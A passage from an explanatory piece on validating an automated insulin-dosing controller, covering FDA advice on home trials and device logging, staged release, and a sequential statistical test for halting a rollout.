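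Trials also show how people behave with the device. FDA warns that users may trust automation too much and check it less often, and that the resulting mistakes cannot always be predicted until people use the device in realistic conditions. It recommends collecting data on what users do when a fault switches the device to a fallback mode, such as a fixed dose. A home trial can also measure how often wearers sleep through an alarm, a rate that must be assumed in a simulation.

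Rare failures become measurable only after release, when thousands of people use the controller. The FDA recommends that devices log their variables, mode changes and user inputs so that the manufacturer can investigate a malfunction or an injury. The same logs can correct the simulator's assumptions about meals and missed meal announcements. They also show how patients respond to the new controller's doses, which no earlier dataset could show.

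A gradual release limits the harm if the simulations were wrong. A thousand wearers produce 14,000 nights of data in two weeks. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, these are equivalent to about 3,900 independent nights, which is still far more than a first trial provides.

The logs contain sensor readings rather than true blood glucose, and a sensor can read falsely low when the wearer lies on it. The manufacturer therefore has to set a separate acceptable rate for sensor-detected lows, ideally by looking at the same people's nights on their previous system. It should also decide before the release what result would halt the release. Wald's test works here too, with one randomly chosen night from each wearer. If the manufacturer set the good and bad rates at 0.1% and 0.2%, as in the earlier example, five failures among the first 500 wearers would be enough to halt the release.
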